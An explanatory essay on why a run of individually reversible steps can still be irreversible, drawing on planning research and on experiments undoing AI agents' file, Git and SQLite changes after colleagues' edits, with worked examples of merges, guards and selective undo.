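# Why a Sequence of Reversible Steps Can Be Irreversible

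## When undoing every step undoes the whole sequence

An action is reversible if someone can still put things back as they were before it. Database designers, software engineers and researchers in automated planning (the branch of AI in which a program works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal) use this idea to decide which actions are safe to take freely and which need more care. They usually judge actions one at a time, so a long plan looks safe if each step can be undone. Often it is safe, and a short proof shows why, but the proof depends on several conditions that fail in ordinary situations.

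Someone outside a front door that locks only with a key can lock it and then unlock it again. If the door is unlocked, they can also drop the key through the letter slot, then open the door and pick the key up. But if they lock the door and then drop the key through the slot, they are stuck outside, because dropping the key can be undone only while the door is unlocked.

### State, step, undo, inverse, compensation

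A *state* is everything that a given description records about the world at one moment. For the door, two entries are enough: whether it is locked and where the key is. A *step* is one action that changes the state, such as an edit, a payment or the turn of a key.

*Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (Daum, Torralba and colleagues, 2016) makes this exact with STRIPS, a standard notation for planning problems. A state s is the set of facts that are true. An action a has a precondition (facts that must hold before anyone can take it), an add list and a delete list. Taking a in s produces the state (s ∪ add(a)) \ del(a), which adds the facts on the add list, then removes those on the delete list, and leaves all other facts unchanged. For example, dropping the key has the precondition "key in hand", adds "key on mat" and deletes "key in hand", with no precondition or effect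 involving the lock.

A step that leads from s to s′ is *reversible in s* if some sequence of available actions leads from s′ back to s. Daum and colleagues call such an action "undoable in s" and use "reversible" for a whole planning problem, but here it describes a single step. The sequence that reverses a step is its *undo*, and it can contain more than one action. In ZenoTravel, a test problem about aircraft, a flight burns fuel, so its undo is to refuel, fly back and refuel again, which restores both the position and the fuel level.

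An *inverse* restores the previous state exactly. A *compensation* is a further action that makes up for a step without fully restoring that state. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, apply the distinction to AI agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks through tools such as file edits and emails. Deleting a file that the agent has just created is an inverse, while cancelling a booked ticket for a fee or sending a correction after a mistaken email is a compensation. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which deals with agents that operate graphical interfaces, makes the same distinction. Clearing a checkbox before it is submitted leaves no trace, whereas a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notification only offsets it.

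### Why the undos chain together

Suppose one step leads from s0 to s1 and a second leads from s1 to s2. Suppose also that each has an undo:

```
forward:   s0 --a--> s1 --b--> s2
back:      s2 --undo b--> s1 --undo a--> s0
```

The undo of b ends in s1, where the undo of a begins, so running the two in that order leads from s2 to s0. The same argument applies to a sequence of any length, since each undo ends in the state where the next one begins.

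For inverses there is a compact way to write this. With a⁻¹ for the inverse of a,

(a then b)⁻¹ = b⁻¹ then a⁻¹.

Undoing the steps in reverse order gives the round trip a, b, b⁻¹, a⁻¹. The middle pair cancels, leaving a, a⁻¹, which also cancels. Undoing them in the original order gives a, b, a⁻¹, b⁻¹, where no neighbouring pair cancels. This may still end in the right place if the operations *commute*, meaning that doing them in either order gives the same result, but in general there is no reason to expect it.

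This mistake is easy to make. The rollback procedure that Zhai and colleagues print runs the undos oldest first. Their experiments could hardly have exposed the problem, because the procedure made only 0.78 undo calls per run on average in the main test, and order matters only when there is more than one.

When several processes run at once, there may be no single last step to undo first. *Bridging Causal Reversibility and Time Reversibility* (2022) gives the usual solution, which is to count as "last" every action that has not yet caused another. One can then undo an action once one has undone all its consequences, and undo unrelated actions in any order. *Transition Systems from Causal Reversible Bundle Event Structures* (2026) has the same rule. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a design for running and repairing AI-generated workflows, also applies it to compensations, so that the system never compensates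 a step before the steps that depend on it. Breaking the rule may fail to restore the starting state. It can even lead to states that no forward run could have reached, as *Reversible Computation in Petri Nets* (2021) points out. This is a hazard for someone trying to get back to where they were, though some modellers want it, for instance when they describe biochemical reactions.

### From one run to every run

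The chain argument concerns one *trajectory*, the whole sequence of states and steps in one run. Daum and colleagues prove a version for an entire planning task, which consists of an initial state I, a set of actions and a goal. Their Proposition 1 can be put this way:

> Every reachable state has a way back to the initial state if and only if every action is reversible in every reachable state where it applies.

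Both halves of the proof are short. (The paper prints the labels "if" and "only if" the other way round.)

Suppose first that every action is reversible in every reachable state where it applies. For any reachable state s, some sequence of actions a1, …, an leads from I to s through states s1, …, sn = s. Each action ai was applied in a reachable state, so it has an undo that leads from si back to the state before it. Applying these undos from last to first leads from s back to I.

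Now suppose that every reachable state has a way back to I. Let a be an action that applies in a reachable state s, and let s′ be the resulting state. Since s′ is also reachable, some sequence leads from s′ to I. Since s is reachable, some sequence leads from I to s. Following the first sequence and then the second leads from s′ back to s, so a is reversible in s.

The undo built in the second half is strange because it takes back a single action by returning to the start and repeating every action that came before it. It still meets the definition, which covers only where the undo ends, not what happens along the way, how long it takes or what resources it uses.

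The same argument proves the converse for a single run. If some sequence of actions leads from the end of a run back to its start, the run and the return form a loop, and the agent can get from any point on the loop to the preceding one by continuing around it. So, as long as each action has one definite outcome and all actions stay available, the agent can return to the start of a run *exactly when* each step was reversible in the state where the agent took it.

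Eiter, Erdem and Faber (2004), in *Plan Reversals for Recovery in Execution Monitoring*, turn the chain into a procedure for an agent that discovers partway through a plan that something went wrong earlier. Their example is a shopping agent that has put the wrong, more expensive milk in its cart. The agent keeps a library whose entries each contain an action, a plan that reverses it and a condition under which the reversal works. Starting with the last action taken, the procedure looks for an entry for that action whose condition holds in the current state, works out the state the reversal would produce, and then does the same for the action before. If no entry fits, it returns "no". The procedure runs in polynomial time and finds a reversal whenever the library's single-step entries can supply one.

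Eiter and colleagues also allow entries for whole sequences. One reason is that reversing a sequence as a whole can take fewer steps. If an agent has moved a block four times, one move can put it back. Another reason is that a sequence may have a ready-made reversal when its individual steps have none. This is consistent with the loop argument because, in their setting, a reverse plan must work from every state in which the agent might have taken the action, and actions can have uncertain outcomes.

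This is a decent argument for the *per-step check*, a test that approves or refuses each step without considering the whole sequence. In planning, a dead end is a state from which the goal cannot be reached. If the goal was reachable at the start and every step so far was reversible, the agent cannot be in a dead end, because it can return to the start and follow a plan that works from there. Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021), in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, therefore treat reversible actions as safe for an agent that plans while it acts. Zhai and colleagues similarly claim that an agent can adapt to any new instruction with almost no extra effort if each of its actions so far either left the world unchanged or has an exact inverse.

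### What the result relies on

So if every step of a run has passed a test of reversibility but the run still has no way to return to its starting state, at least one assumption in the argument was false for that run. The cases below remove seven distinct assumptions, one or two at a time.

1. Someone checked each step in the state where the agent actually took it. This is the condition that fails at the front door, where the check on dropping the key assumed an unlocked door. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2026), in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, build the point into the definition by calling an action reversible relative to a set of states; outside that set there is no guarantee, since the right undo can depend on facts that the action never touched.

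2. The state records everything that matters. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), a classification of AI agents' actions, has the example of a deleted public message that its readers may still remember. If the state covers only what is on the server, deletion is an exact inverse, and the proof goes through while leaving out the thing the sender cares about.

3. Nobody else changes the state. The undo of a step starts from the state that the step left behind, and if a colleague has edited the file since then, restoring the saved copy can erase the colleague's work, as *Can You Undo It?* also notes.

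4. All the undos run, and they run last step first. A rollback that stops halfway leaves the world in some intermediate state that may be worse than either end, and taking back an early step while later ones stand is a different operation from retracing the run.

5. Each undo is still available when its turn comes. Many have a *reversal window*, a period after which they lapse, like the return period on a purchase. Last-step-first order is unkind here: the undo of the first step has to outlast the rest of the run and every other undo as well.

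6. Each undo restores the previous state exactly. After a compensation the next undo starts from a state that is only close to the one it was meant for, and small losses such as cancellation fees add up over a long run. There is one forgiving case. Daum and colleagues also study returns to a state "at least as good" as the old one, meaning that every fact that was true before is true again, perhaps with others. If no action or goal requires a fact to be false, these returns chain together just as exact ones do, because an extra true fact can never block a later undo. A missing fee does not fit that pattern.

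7. The aim is to recover a state and not to erase a history. Undo actions make the run longer; they remove nothing from it. For some requirements this is fatal. A *safety property*, in the sense that Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, sets out, is a requirement on whole runs such that every violation already shows in some finite opening stretch, after which no continuation can satisfy the requirement. "The door is never unlocked at night" is an example. Someone who unlocks it at midnight and locks it again a minute later has restored the state exactly and has still broken the rule.

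## Automated planning: the right undo depends on facts the action did not touch

Since a STRIPS action changes only the facts on its add and delete lists, it is tempting to conclude that anyone who wants to take it back needs to look only at those same facts. Daum and colleagues give a small counterexample with two facts, p and q. With the preconditions filled in, it looks like this:

| Action | Needs | Adds | Deletes |
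|---|---|---|---|
| a | p | nothing | p |
| a1 | nothing | p, q | nothing |
| a2 | nothing | p | q |

Suppose p means that a website is online and q means that it accepts new sign-ups. Action a takes the site offline, a1 restarts it with sign-ups open, and a2 restarts it with sign-ups closed. Both restarts bring back p, but a1 is the right undo only if sign-ups were open before, and a2 only if they were closed. The right undo therefore depends on q, which a neither checks nor changes.

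An undo that an agent chooses early may be wrong by the time the agent runs it. Suppose the site is online with sign-ups open. The agent takes it offline and records a1 as the undo, which is correct at that point. The agent then closes sign-ups with action b, which requires q and deletes it.

```
{p, q} --a--> {q} --b--> { }
```

Later the agent has to bring the site back online while keeping sign-ups closed. The right result is {p}, which a2 produces. The recorded a1 produces {p, q}, so it also reverses b. No error message appears, because a1 has no precondition that could fail.

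The same a1 works for someone who wants to cancel the whole run, since it leads from the last state straight back to the first. Both steps were reversible in the states where the agent took them, so the chain argument holds and a way back exists. Action b only invalidated the log entry for undoing a alone.

### Reversible in which states?

An action can be undoable in one particular state, in every state reachable from the initial state, or in every state where its precondition holds, including unreachable ones. Daum and colleagues call the last kind "universally undoable". Their method tests for it partly because checking only the reachable states would require knowing which states those are, and partly because a universal result remains valid when the initial state or the goal changes.

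This approach also raises some false alarms. In Barman, a test problem about a robot bartender, the robot can put a container on the table and undo this by grasping it again. But STRIPS also allows an impossible state in which the container is both in the robot's hand and on the table. The undo does not restore that state, because grasping deletes "on the table". Adding known invariants, such as "never both held and on the table", rules out many of these impossible states.

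### Undo plans that observe and branch

Checking the states one by one is rarely feasible. In the paper's benchmark tests, an average of 174 facts that an action did not touch might matter to its undo, and each combination of their values is a separate case. Daum and colleagues therefore turn the check into a *contingent planning* problem, in which the exact state is unknown but the plan can include observations and branch on their results.

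For each untouched fact, the translated problem records whether it was true before the action and whether it has the same value now. The planner must find a plan that makes the action's precondition true again and returns every untouched fact to its old value. Some actions overwrite facts whose earlier values their preconditions do not specify. Those values cannot be recovered by observing the state after the action, so the method creates a separate planning problem for each possible combination of them. The action is universally undoable exactly when all these problems have solutions.

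For the website, the resulting plan is to check q, then run a1 if q is true and a2 if q is false. An agent that had recorded this plan, and not just a1, would have chosen correctly after b.

Undoing a single action can require a long plan. In Satellite, another test problem, undoing the switching off of an instrument begins with switching it back on, which wipes its calibration. The satellite must then turn to a calibration target, and the turn it needs depends on where it is pointing. The planner found an undo plan with 20 ordinary actions and 6 observations.

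Even if no plan can undo an action in every state, one may undo it in some. To find those states, Daum and colleagues let the planner give up on a branch at a high cost, and they average costs over the branches. If they added the costs or took the highest one, giving up at once would be at least as good as any plan that gives up on some branch. With a high enough cost for giving up, the best plan gives up only where no undo could succeed. The cost that guarantees this is enormous, so they used a cost of 3 in their experiments. They found partial undo plans for five types of action, and most of these plans worked in half of the cases.

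The paper also names a weaker property, *rectifiability*, which means that one can always return to a state at least as good as the old one. In the test problem Movie, rewinding a film is rectifiable but not undoable. The agent can restore every fact that rewinding removes, but no action deletes the fact that rewinding adds, "movie rewound".

### Competition benchmarks and a cloud interface

The main experiment tested rectifiability in 35 domains from planning competitions between 1998 and 2014. It covered 48,800 planning tasks, with a limit of ten minutes each. In nine domains a simple older test was enough, because every action has a single counterpart that restores whatever the action deletes. The new method found undo plans in four domains and proved many actions non-rectifiable in 17. It added little in another four, and in the last domain the tasks were too large for the planner to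 read. The paper counts one domain, Miconic, in both of the first two groups. Most of the undo plans took less than a second to find.

A negative verdict does not prove that an action cannot be undone. In the GED domain, every action is undoable in every reachable state, but the test rejected many of them because the invariants had not excluded all the impossible states.

A second experiment used a model of 35 operations from Amazon's EC2, a service that rents out virtual servers. Ingo Weber and colleagues had built the model to help administrators check in advance which operations they could undo. Many operations, such as resizing a server, require stopping and restarting it, and a restart may overwrite settings that administrators cannot restore through the interface. Changing the server back to its original size does not restore those settings, and it requires another restart. Administrators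 cannot repair the damage another way, because every tool for managing these resources uses the same interface.

Weber's checker took 3 seconds in total, but it examined only some of the relevant states, so it could in principle pass an operation that was not undoable. It also needed people to supply background facts. Without the fact that a stopped server has no IP address, for instance, it wrongly classed starting a server as impossible to undo. Daum and colleagues' method took about 15 seconds, worked out the missing facts itself and classified all 35 operations correctly. It found only "create-autoscaling-group" not undoable, and that operation is still rectifiable.

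This nearly clean result is hard to reconcile with the warning about restarts. The model probably leaves out the settings that a restart overwrites, in which case losing them could not make any operation count as irreversible.

### Reverse plans for actions and for sequences

An agent that wants to undo something often does not know which state it has to return to. Eiter, Erdem and Faber (2008), in *Undoing the effects of action sequences*, say this is how undoing differs from ordinary planning. They propose the *reverse plan*, a fixed sequence of actions that leads back to the earlier state whatever that state was. A *conditional reverse plan* works only if the current state meets some condition.

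Eiter and colleagues' earlier paper gives the example of an agent that throws a block, which may land anywhere. "Carry the block to where it was" is a reverse plan, while "carry the block from location 4 to where it was" is a conditional reverse plan because it works only if the block landed on location 4.

On the website, action a has no reverse plan because any undo must use a1 or a2, and each sets q to a fixed value regardless of what it was. Only a conditional plan can undo a, using a1 if q is true and a2 if q is false. Action b has no reverse plan either, because only a1 can make q true again, and a1 also makes p true, whether or not it was true before.

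But the sequence "a, then b" does have a reverse plan, a1. Since a needs p and b needs q, the sequence can only run from a state where both facts are true, and a1 restores that state.

So we cannot infer whether a sequence is reversible from whether its steps are, unless we judge each step in the state in which the agent took it. A per-step check that requires a reverse plan for every action would reject both a and b, even though the pair is easy to reverse. A check that accepts an action because it can be undone in some other state makes the opposite mistake, such as allowing the agent to drop the key through the slot of a locked door.

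### One undo for every state

Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, call an action *uniformly reversible* if a single reverse plan works in all the states under consideration. Chrpa and colleagues later worked out when this holds for every state in which the action applies. For an action that changes only variables mentioned in its precondition, it holds exactly when some reverse plan involves only those variables too. (This assumes that every variable has at least two possible values.)

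In their example, a truck drives from A to B on one-way roads and can return through C. If trucks can always enter C, "drive to C, then to A" undoes the trip in every state. If a truck may enter only a free location, the same plan works only when C is free, and the drive from A to B does not affect whether it is.

This suggests a rule for undo logs. An agent can run a recorded undo at any time, and reverse only that action, if the undo involves only variables in the action's own precondition and no later step has changed any of them. On the website, a1 doesn't meet these conditions because it sets q. Actions that meet them are the best candidates for the kind of single reversibility score that some researchers give to AI agents' tool calls.

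Deciding whether an action is reversible can be as hard as planning itself. Morak and colleagues showed in 2020 that the problem is PSPACE-hard if reverse plans can have any length. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with problem size, and nobody knows a fast general method for the hardest of them.

The proof turns any planning problem into a question about reversibility. It adds an artificial state, a "start" action that leads from that state to the problem's initial state, and an "end" action that leads from any goal state back to the artificial state. The start action is then reversible exactly when the planning problem has a solution. Checking reversibility is easier when reverse plans are limited to polynomial length, but it is still harder than planning with the same limit.

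In their 2026 paper on lifted planning, Morak and colleagues asked the same question about general action types, such as "load any package into any truck". If an arbitrary logical formula can specify the relevant states, no algorithm can answer the question in every case. For a fixed set of objects, the question is decidable but EXPSPACE-complete, so the worst cases provably need exponential memory, more than any problem in PSPACE. But if one reverse plan has to work in every state, the question is no harder for an action type than for a single action, because such a plan can involve only facts in the action's precondition.

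### Actions with uncertain outcomes

*Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024) drops the chain argument's assumption that each action has one definite outcome. An action is *weakly reversible* if each of its outcomes leaves some chance of getting back, and *strongly reversible* if the agent is certain to get back eventually. This certainty depends on a fairness assumption that if an action is repeated forever, each of its possible outcomes keeps occurring.

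Their example is airing a room by opening the door and the window. The action requires a closed window, but the door may be open or closed beforehand. Closing the window may break it, and no action repairs it, so airing the room is only weakly reversible. In a variant, closing the window can break it only while the door is open. If the door was closed at the start, closing the door and then the window is guaranteed to restore the original state. If the door was open, there is no such guarantee. Closing the door first would protect the window, but the only way to reopen the door is to air the room, which opens the window again.

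After the airing, both cases look the same because the action has overwritten whether the door was open before. The agent can no longer observe that fact, unlike the sign-ups on the website, so it needs a record. Med and colleagues prove more generally that if an action can change a variable that its precondition does not mention, no single policy (a rule for what to do in each state) guarantees a return to every possible earlier state.

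Weak reversibility also becomes less reliable over a sequence of actions. If each of ten independent undos works nine times in ten, all ten work only about a third of the time. Strong reversibility guarantees the undo but is harder to check. According to *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025), deciding weak reversibility is PSPACE-complete, the same as for actions with definite outcomes. Deciding strong reversibility is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst cases provably take exponential time.

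Undoing an action may cost too much even when it is guaranteed to succeed. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) gives the example of a shopping agent. Undoing "add to cart" costs at most one unit. Undoing "place order", so that the item is in the cart again, costs at least 3 units if the order has not shipped and at least 12 if the agent has to return the item. This cost has no upper limit, because the item may become unavailable each time the agent tries to put it back in the cart. Under the fairness assumption the agent will eventually succeed, but the number of attempts can't be predicted. The paper suggests asking a human before any action whose undo cost has no acceptable limit.

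They tested 1,871 actions from 20 benchmark domains and certified 900 as at least weakly reversible. Of these, 383 had a guaranteed return of at most two actions. For another 506, the method found a guaranteed return but no limit on the number of actions it could take. All but two of those came from the ZenoTravel domain. The method showed 158 actions to be irreversible and left 813 unclassified. It searched only for undos that stay within the variables of the action's precondition, so it may have missed a limit for some of the 506.

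Undoing a whole run can have a high cost even when the cost of undoing each step is limited. If each of 50 steps has a guaranteed undo that costs at most 5 units, every step may pass a check with a limit of 5, yet returning to the start may cost 250.

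## Undoing an AI agent's change after a colleague has worked on it

The planning methods above assume that nobody else changes the state between an action and its undo. That assumption often fails when people share files with an AI agent, because a colleague may edit a file before anyone notices the agent's mistake.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi tested this situation with text files, Git (the version control system most programmers use) and SQLite (a small database). They wrote the test data themselves and chose cases to test particular claims about recovery. Their counts therefore show that a failure can happen and how, but not how often it happens in practice.

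### Three ways to take back a file edit

For the file experiment they used four versions of a text, with plain or Unicode characters and with either of the two common line endings. They combined these with four scenarios and three recovery policies, which makes 48 observations. One policy writes the saved copy back whatever the file now contains. Another does so only if the file is still exactly as the agent left it. The last runs a three-way merge, explained below. All four versions of the text gave the same result in every combination:

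| What happened | Write back the saved copy | Write back only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| Colleague edited another paragraph | Erases the colleague's edit | Defers | Removes the agent's edit, keeps the colleague's |
| Colleague edited the same line | Erases the colleague's edit | Defers | Defers |
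| No copy could be saved beforehand | Agent's edit withheld | Agent's edit withheld | Agent's edit withheld |

"Defers" means the procedure does not change the file, so the agent's mistake stays until someone deals with it. The bottom row counts the same four cases three times because the recovery policies never ran. Without a saved copy, the edit got the strictest of the paper's five reversibility ratings and did not go ahead.

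In *CoAgent* (2026), a design for several agents that work on one system, every tool saves whatever its undo will need before it acts. Before deleting a database, for example, the tool copies the structure and all the rows, because they can't be reconstructed afterwards.

### Restoring a state and removing a change

Let s0 be the state before the agent's change a, and let b be the colleague's later change. The current state is b(a(s0)), and "undo the agent's change" can now mean two things:

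- return to the starting state, s0;
- remove only the agent's change, which gives b(s0).

*Baseline* (2025), a system for versioning data, defines the second goal as the state that would exist if the unwanted operation had never occurred but all the later ones had. If nobody has acted since the agent, both goals give s0. Once a colleague has acted, the two results differ by the colleague's work. A test in which nobody else changes the file does not show which goal an undo serves, so Waghmare and Sufi recommend checking separately that the mistake is gone and that later work has survived.

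The chain argument only achieves the first goal, returning to s0, because it requires undoing b before a, and people want to keep b. Restoring a saved copy has the same limitation, because it replaces the current state with s0, whatever that state contains.

An undo that reverses only the agent's change can keep the colleague's work. Here s0 is the original state, a is the agent's change, and b is the colleague's later change. If a and b commute, then b(a(s0)) is the same state as a(b(s0)), so applying a⁻¹ leaves b(s0), provided that a⁻¹ also works on a state that already includes b.

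Sometimes b(s0) has no clear meaning. If the colleague reworded a sentence that the agent added, we can't say what the colleague would have done without that sentence.

### How a three-way merge works

A three-way merge combines two versions of a file by comparing each with a common base. People mostly use it to join the work of two programmers who started from the same version. To take a change back, the base is the version the agent left behind, and the two versions to combine are the one from before the agent's edit and the current one. Here is an example in which the agent wrongly raised a price and a colleague then extended the return period:

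| Line | Before the agent | Base: after the agent | Current | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 40 | 45 | 45 | 40 |
| Delivery | free | free | free | free |
| Returns | 30 days | 30 days | 60 days | 60 days |

*Analyzing and Evaluating the Behavior of Git Diff and Merge* (Glodny, 2025) describes the procedure in Git. Git compares the base with each of the other versions, line by line. If only one version differs from the base, Git uses that version's text. If both differ in the same way, it applies the change once. If they differ in incompatible ways, it reports a conflict. If the colleague had changed the price to 48, one difference would change 45 to 40 and the other would change 45 to 48, so a person would have to choose.

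The merge compares text without interpreting its meaning. If the colleague had used the price of 45 to calculate a total further down the page, the merge would restore the price of 40 and leave the total wrong, without reporting a conflict.

It can also miss a clash in the text itself. Glodny replayed 57,050 file merges from the history of the Git project with four comparison algorithms. In four of the merges, no algorithm reported a conflict, yet the results differed. This happened because an algorithm can treat two additions at the same place as separate changes, depending on how it matches repeated lines such as blank ones. About 28% of the merges produced a conflict with at least one algorithm, but this is only a loose guide to how often an undo would have to defer, since a branch usually contains more changes than a single agent edit.

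### Whole snapshots and narrower ones

*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared the two goals on 300 changes to the prompts, tools and settings around a language model. After each change, the researchers made a second, legitimate one, and the undo had to remove the first and keep the second. Restoring a full snapshot could never succeed in this test, because the snapshot was taken before the second change and restoring it erased both.

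Restoring a snapshot of only the values the first change had touched succeeded in all 300 cases when the second change was in a different part of the system. When both changes were in the same part, such as two items in one list, it succeeded in 159. The paper's own proposal, in which a language model writes a recovery program for each change, did worse. It succeeded in 243 cases when the changes were in different parts and 131 when they were in the same part.

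Some coding agents restore whole files. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an undo command that restores the old version of every file that differs from a snapshot. As described, it would also revert files that only a colleague had changed since the snapshot. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, checkpoints normally leave out other people's edits unless those edits are in files the agent also edited. Anthropic recommends Git for collaboration. *StagedWorkspace* (2026), a workspace for office documents, stores human edits as separate patches and rolls back by applying inverse patches, which is closer to removing a change than to restoring a whole file.

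### Git: "go back one commit"

Git stores a project's history as a series of *commits*. Each commit is a snapshot of all the files, with a pointer to its parent, the commit before it. A *branch* is a name for the latest commit, or tip, in a line of work. Git builds the next commit from the *staging area*, which holds the file versions someone has selected for it.

Waghmare and Sufi ran six Git and SQLite tools in 16 scenarios, each with two sets of test data. When they repeated all the runs, they got identical results. The two tools that only read data changed nothing.

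The documented undo for the agent's commit was a *soft reset* to HEAD~1. According to the manual for Git (2026), a soft reset moves the tip of the branch and leaves the files and the staging area as they are. When nothing else had happened, it restored everything the experiment measured. When a contributor had added a commit after the agent's, it removed the wrong one:

```
before the agent:            P
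after the agent:             P <- A
after the contributor:       P <- A <- C
after the recorded undo:     P <- A
```

HEAD~1 means "the parent of the current tip", according to Git's *Specifying Revisions*. Right after the agent's commit A, that parent was P. After the contributor's commit C, the parent was A, so the undo removed C from the branch and left the mistake there.

The contributor's file remained on disk, and Git saves the old tip as ORIG_HEAD, so someone who notices can restore C. This failure is therefore less severe than overwriting a file.

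Recording P's identifier instead of HEAD~1 would make the reset go to P, but that would remove both A and C from the branch. Git's command for undoing A while keeping C is revert, which its manual describes as recording a new commit that reverses an earlier one. Glodny explains that revert is a three-way merge, with A as the base and P and C as the versions to combine. Waghmare and Sufi did not test revert.

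Two of their other Git failures happened without a colleague's involvement. One began in the middle of a merge. During a merge, Git keeps marker files that record, among other things, which commit is being merged in. The agent's commit completed the merge and cleared these files. The soft reset restored the branch tip, staging area and working files, but not the markers, so the next commit would have only one parent. The history would then contain the merged text without a record of the merge.

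In the other case, a user had staged one version of a file and then kept editing it. After the agent unstaged the file, staging it again added the newer version instead of the one the user had selected.

*AgentRewind* (2026) describes a tool that rewinds an agent's workspace. If the workspace's top folder is a Git repository, the tool restores the files but leaves the agent's commits in the history. A soft reset does the opposite, removing the commits from the branch but leaving the files as they are. Only 2 of the paper's 82 test tasks used a workspace whose top folder was a Git repository.

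### SQLite: a perfect match that loses a row

In the database experiment, the agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo dropped the table. SQLite's *Requirement Matrix Details* specifies that dropping a table removes it completely from the database's structure and the disk file, so the undo also deleted the new row. In both tests, the database then matched its original state exactly, so a check that compared only the start and end states would have passed this undo.

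A three-way merge would not help here, because the row cannot exist without the table. Someone has to decide whether to keep the table, move the row elsewhere, or delete the row along with the table.

Even when no row had been added later, dropping the agent's table did not always restore the original state. If the table used SQLite's AUTOINCREMENT option to number its rows, an empty internal table remained in the database.

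Changing existing rows was easier to undo, though not in the obvious way. SQL has a ROLLBACK command that cancels unfinished changes, but the agent's tool made its changes permanent before it returned, so ROLLBACK had nothing to cancel. What worked was to save the old value and write it back on a condition. For the price example, the command would be:

```
UPDATE products SET price = 40
WHERE id = 7 AND price = 45;
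```

This kind of command restored the agent's row and kept the colleague's change if the colleague had changed a different row. If they had both changed the same row, the condition matched nothing, so the colleague's value stayed in place.

### Guards and what they cost

The condition "AND price = 45" is a *guard*, a test that blocks an undo if the state is no longer as the agent left it. Waghmare and Sufi also put guards on the file, the tip of the Git branch and the new table, and every guard protected the colleague's work.

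The same idea is common for ordinary writes. *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)* (Fielding and Reschke, 2014), a web standard since replaced by a newer edition, defines requests that take effect only if a stated condition holds, partly to stop one user's save from overwriting another's.

When a guard blocks an undo, the mistake stays in place, and people may go on building on it. The longer an error goes unnoticed, the more likely it is that something has changed and the guard will block the undo. A coarse guard also blocks undos that would have been harmless. The file guard deferred in all four cases where the colleague had edited a separate paragraph, although the three-way merge handled every one. *Aegis OS* (2026), a system for coding agents that share files, merges separate edits automatically, but if two agents have changed the same lines incompatibly, it cancels the entire commit,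 including the files that had no conflict.

A narrower guard blocks fewer undos but can miss a dependency. In the price example, a guard on the price line would allow the undo even though the colleague's total depends on the price.

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) extends the guard to cover this case. Each file has a version number, and an agent can write only if the file versions it has read are still current. Otherwise, the agent gets the file's current content and a list of what has changed, so it can replan. It also gets a short reservation on the file so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

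Git's built-in checks would not have protected the contributor's commit. `git reset --keep` stops if it would change a file that has uncommitted changes, but the contributor had already committed theirs. Preventing this loss requires checking, before the reset, that the agent's commit is still the latest one on the branch.

If a program checks a file and then overwrites it, a colleague can save an edit between the two steps, and the overwrite will erase it. The conditional SQL command avoids this because it checks and writes in a single operation. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, the later edits always came before the undo began, so they did not test how well the other guards work when people and agents write at the same time.

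## Taking back an early edit in a shared document

If two changes commute, someone can take back the first and keep the second. Edits to a shared text often do not commute, even when they change different words.

Take the text "cat" and count positions from 0. Alice adds "s" at position 3, and then Bob inserts "the " at position 0:

```
cat  --insert "s" at 3-->  cats  --insert "the " at 0-->  the cats
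```

Alice's editor recorded "delete position 3" as the undo of her edit. In "cats", that removes the "s". Bob's four characters moved the "s" to position 7, so in "the cats" the same command removes the space and leaves "thecats". The correct undo is now "delete position 7". No error message appears when the editor runs the old command, just as none appeared when the website came back online with sign-ups open.

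The two edits do not commute, because applying them in the other order gives a different text. Bob's insertion turns "cat" into "the cat", and Alice's then turns that into "thes cat".

Undoing both edits in reverse order still works. Bob's undo deletes the first four characters, leaving "cats", and Alice's then deletes the character at position 3, leaving "cat". But if Alice's recorded undo runs first, the text becomes "thecats". Bob's undo then deletes "thec" and leaves "ats".

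### Moving an edit to the end of the history

Suppose Alice wants to remove only the "s". The editor could undo Bob's edit, undo hers and then redo Bob's, but Bob would see his work vanish and reappear. *Selective undo* takes back one chosen edit from anywhere in the history without disturbing the others on the screen. Prakash and Knister, in *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems* (1994), work out what the edit would have looked like if it had come last, and then invert that version.

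Their method needs a function that makes two neighbouring edits change places. Given A followed by B, it returns adjusted edits B′ and A′ such that

A then B = B′ then A′.

Here B′ is the same as B, "insert 'the ' at 0". A′ is "insert 's' at 7", because Bob's text is already there when Alice's letter is inserted. The inverse of A′ is "delete position 7", which is the undo Alice needs. If more edits follow Bob's, the method moves Alice's edit past each of them in turn. It then runs the inverse of the moved edit and adds that inverse to the end of the history as a new edit, so Alice can later undo the undo.

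Both orders must produce the same text, but B′ must also be the edit that Bob would have made if Alice had done nothing, or cancelling A′ would leave the wrong result. This second condition depends on what Bob meant, and Prakash and Knister accept that nobody can verify it formally. *Baseline*, the data versioning system from the previous section, likewise treats its rules for moving operations as axioms that define what "doing the same thing" in a different state means. One can still test the rules for surprises, for example by carrying an operation to another version and back, which should return the original operation.

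### When two edits conflict

Some edits cannot be reordered. If Alice draws a circle and Bob resizes it, the resizing cannot come first. Prakash and Knister say that such operations *conflict*, and Alice cannot undo hers unless Bob's is undone too. *Baseline* instead finds dependencies by trying to move the later operation back before the earlier one. Adding an item to a list cannot move back before creating the list, so the addition depends on the creation.

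If B conflicts with A but Bob has already undone B, Alice should be able to undo A. Prakash and Knister's full algorithm therefore links each edit to its undo. If B would block undoing A, the algorithm removes B and its undo from a temporary copy of the history. In the worst case, the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of later edits.

Berlage's *A selective undo mechanism for graphical user interfaces based on command objects* (1994) proposes a simpler rule, which is to apply the undo to the current state "if that is meaningful", regardless of the history in between. Berlage argues that users find this more natural.

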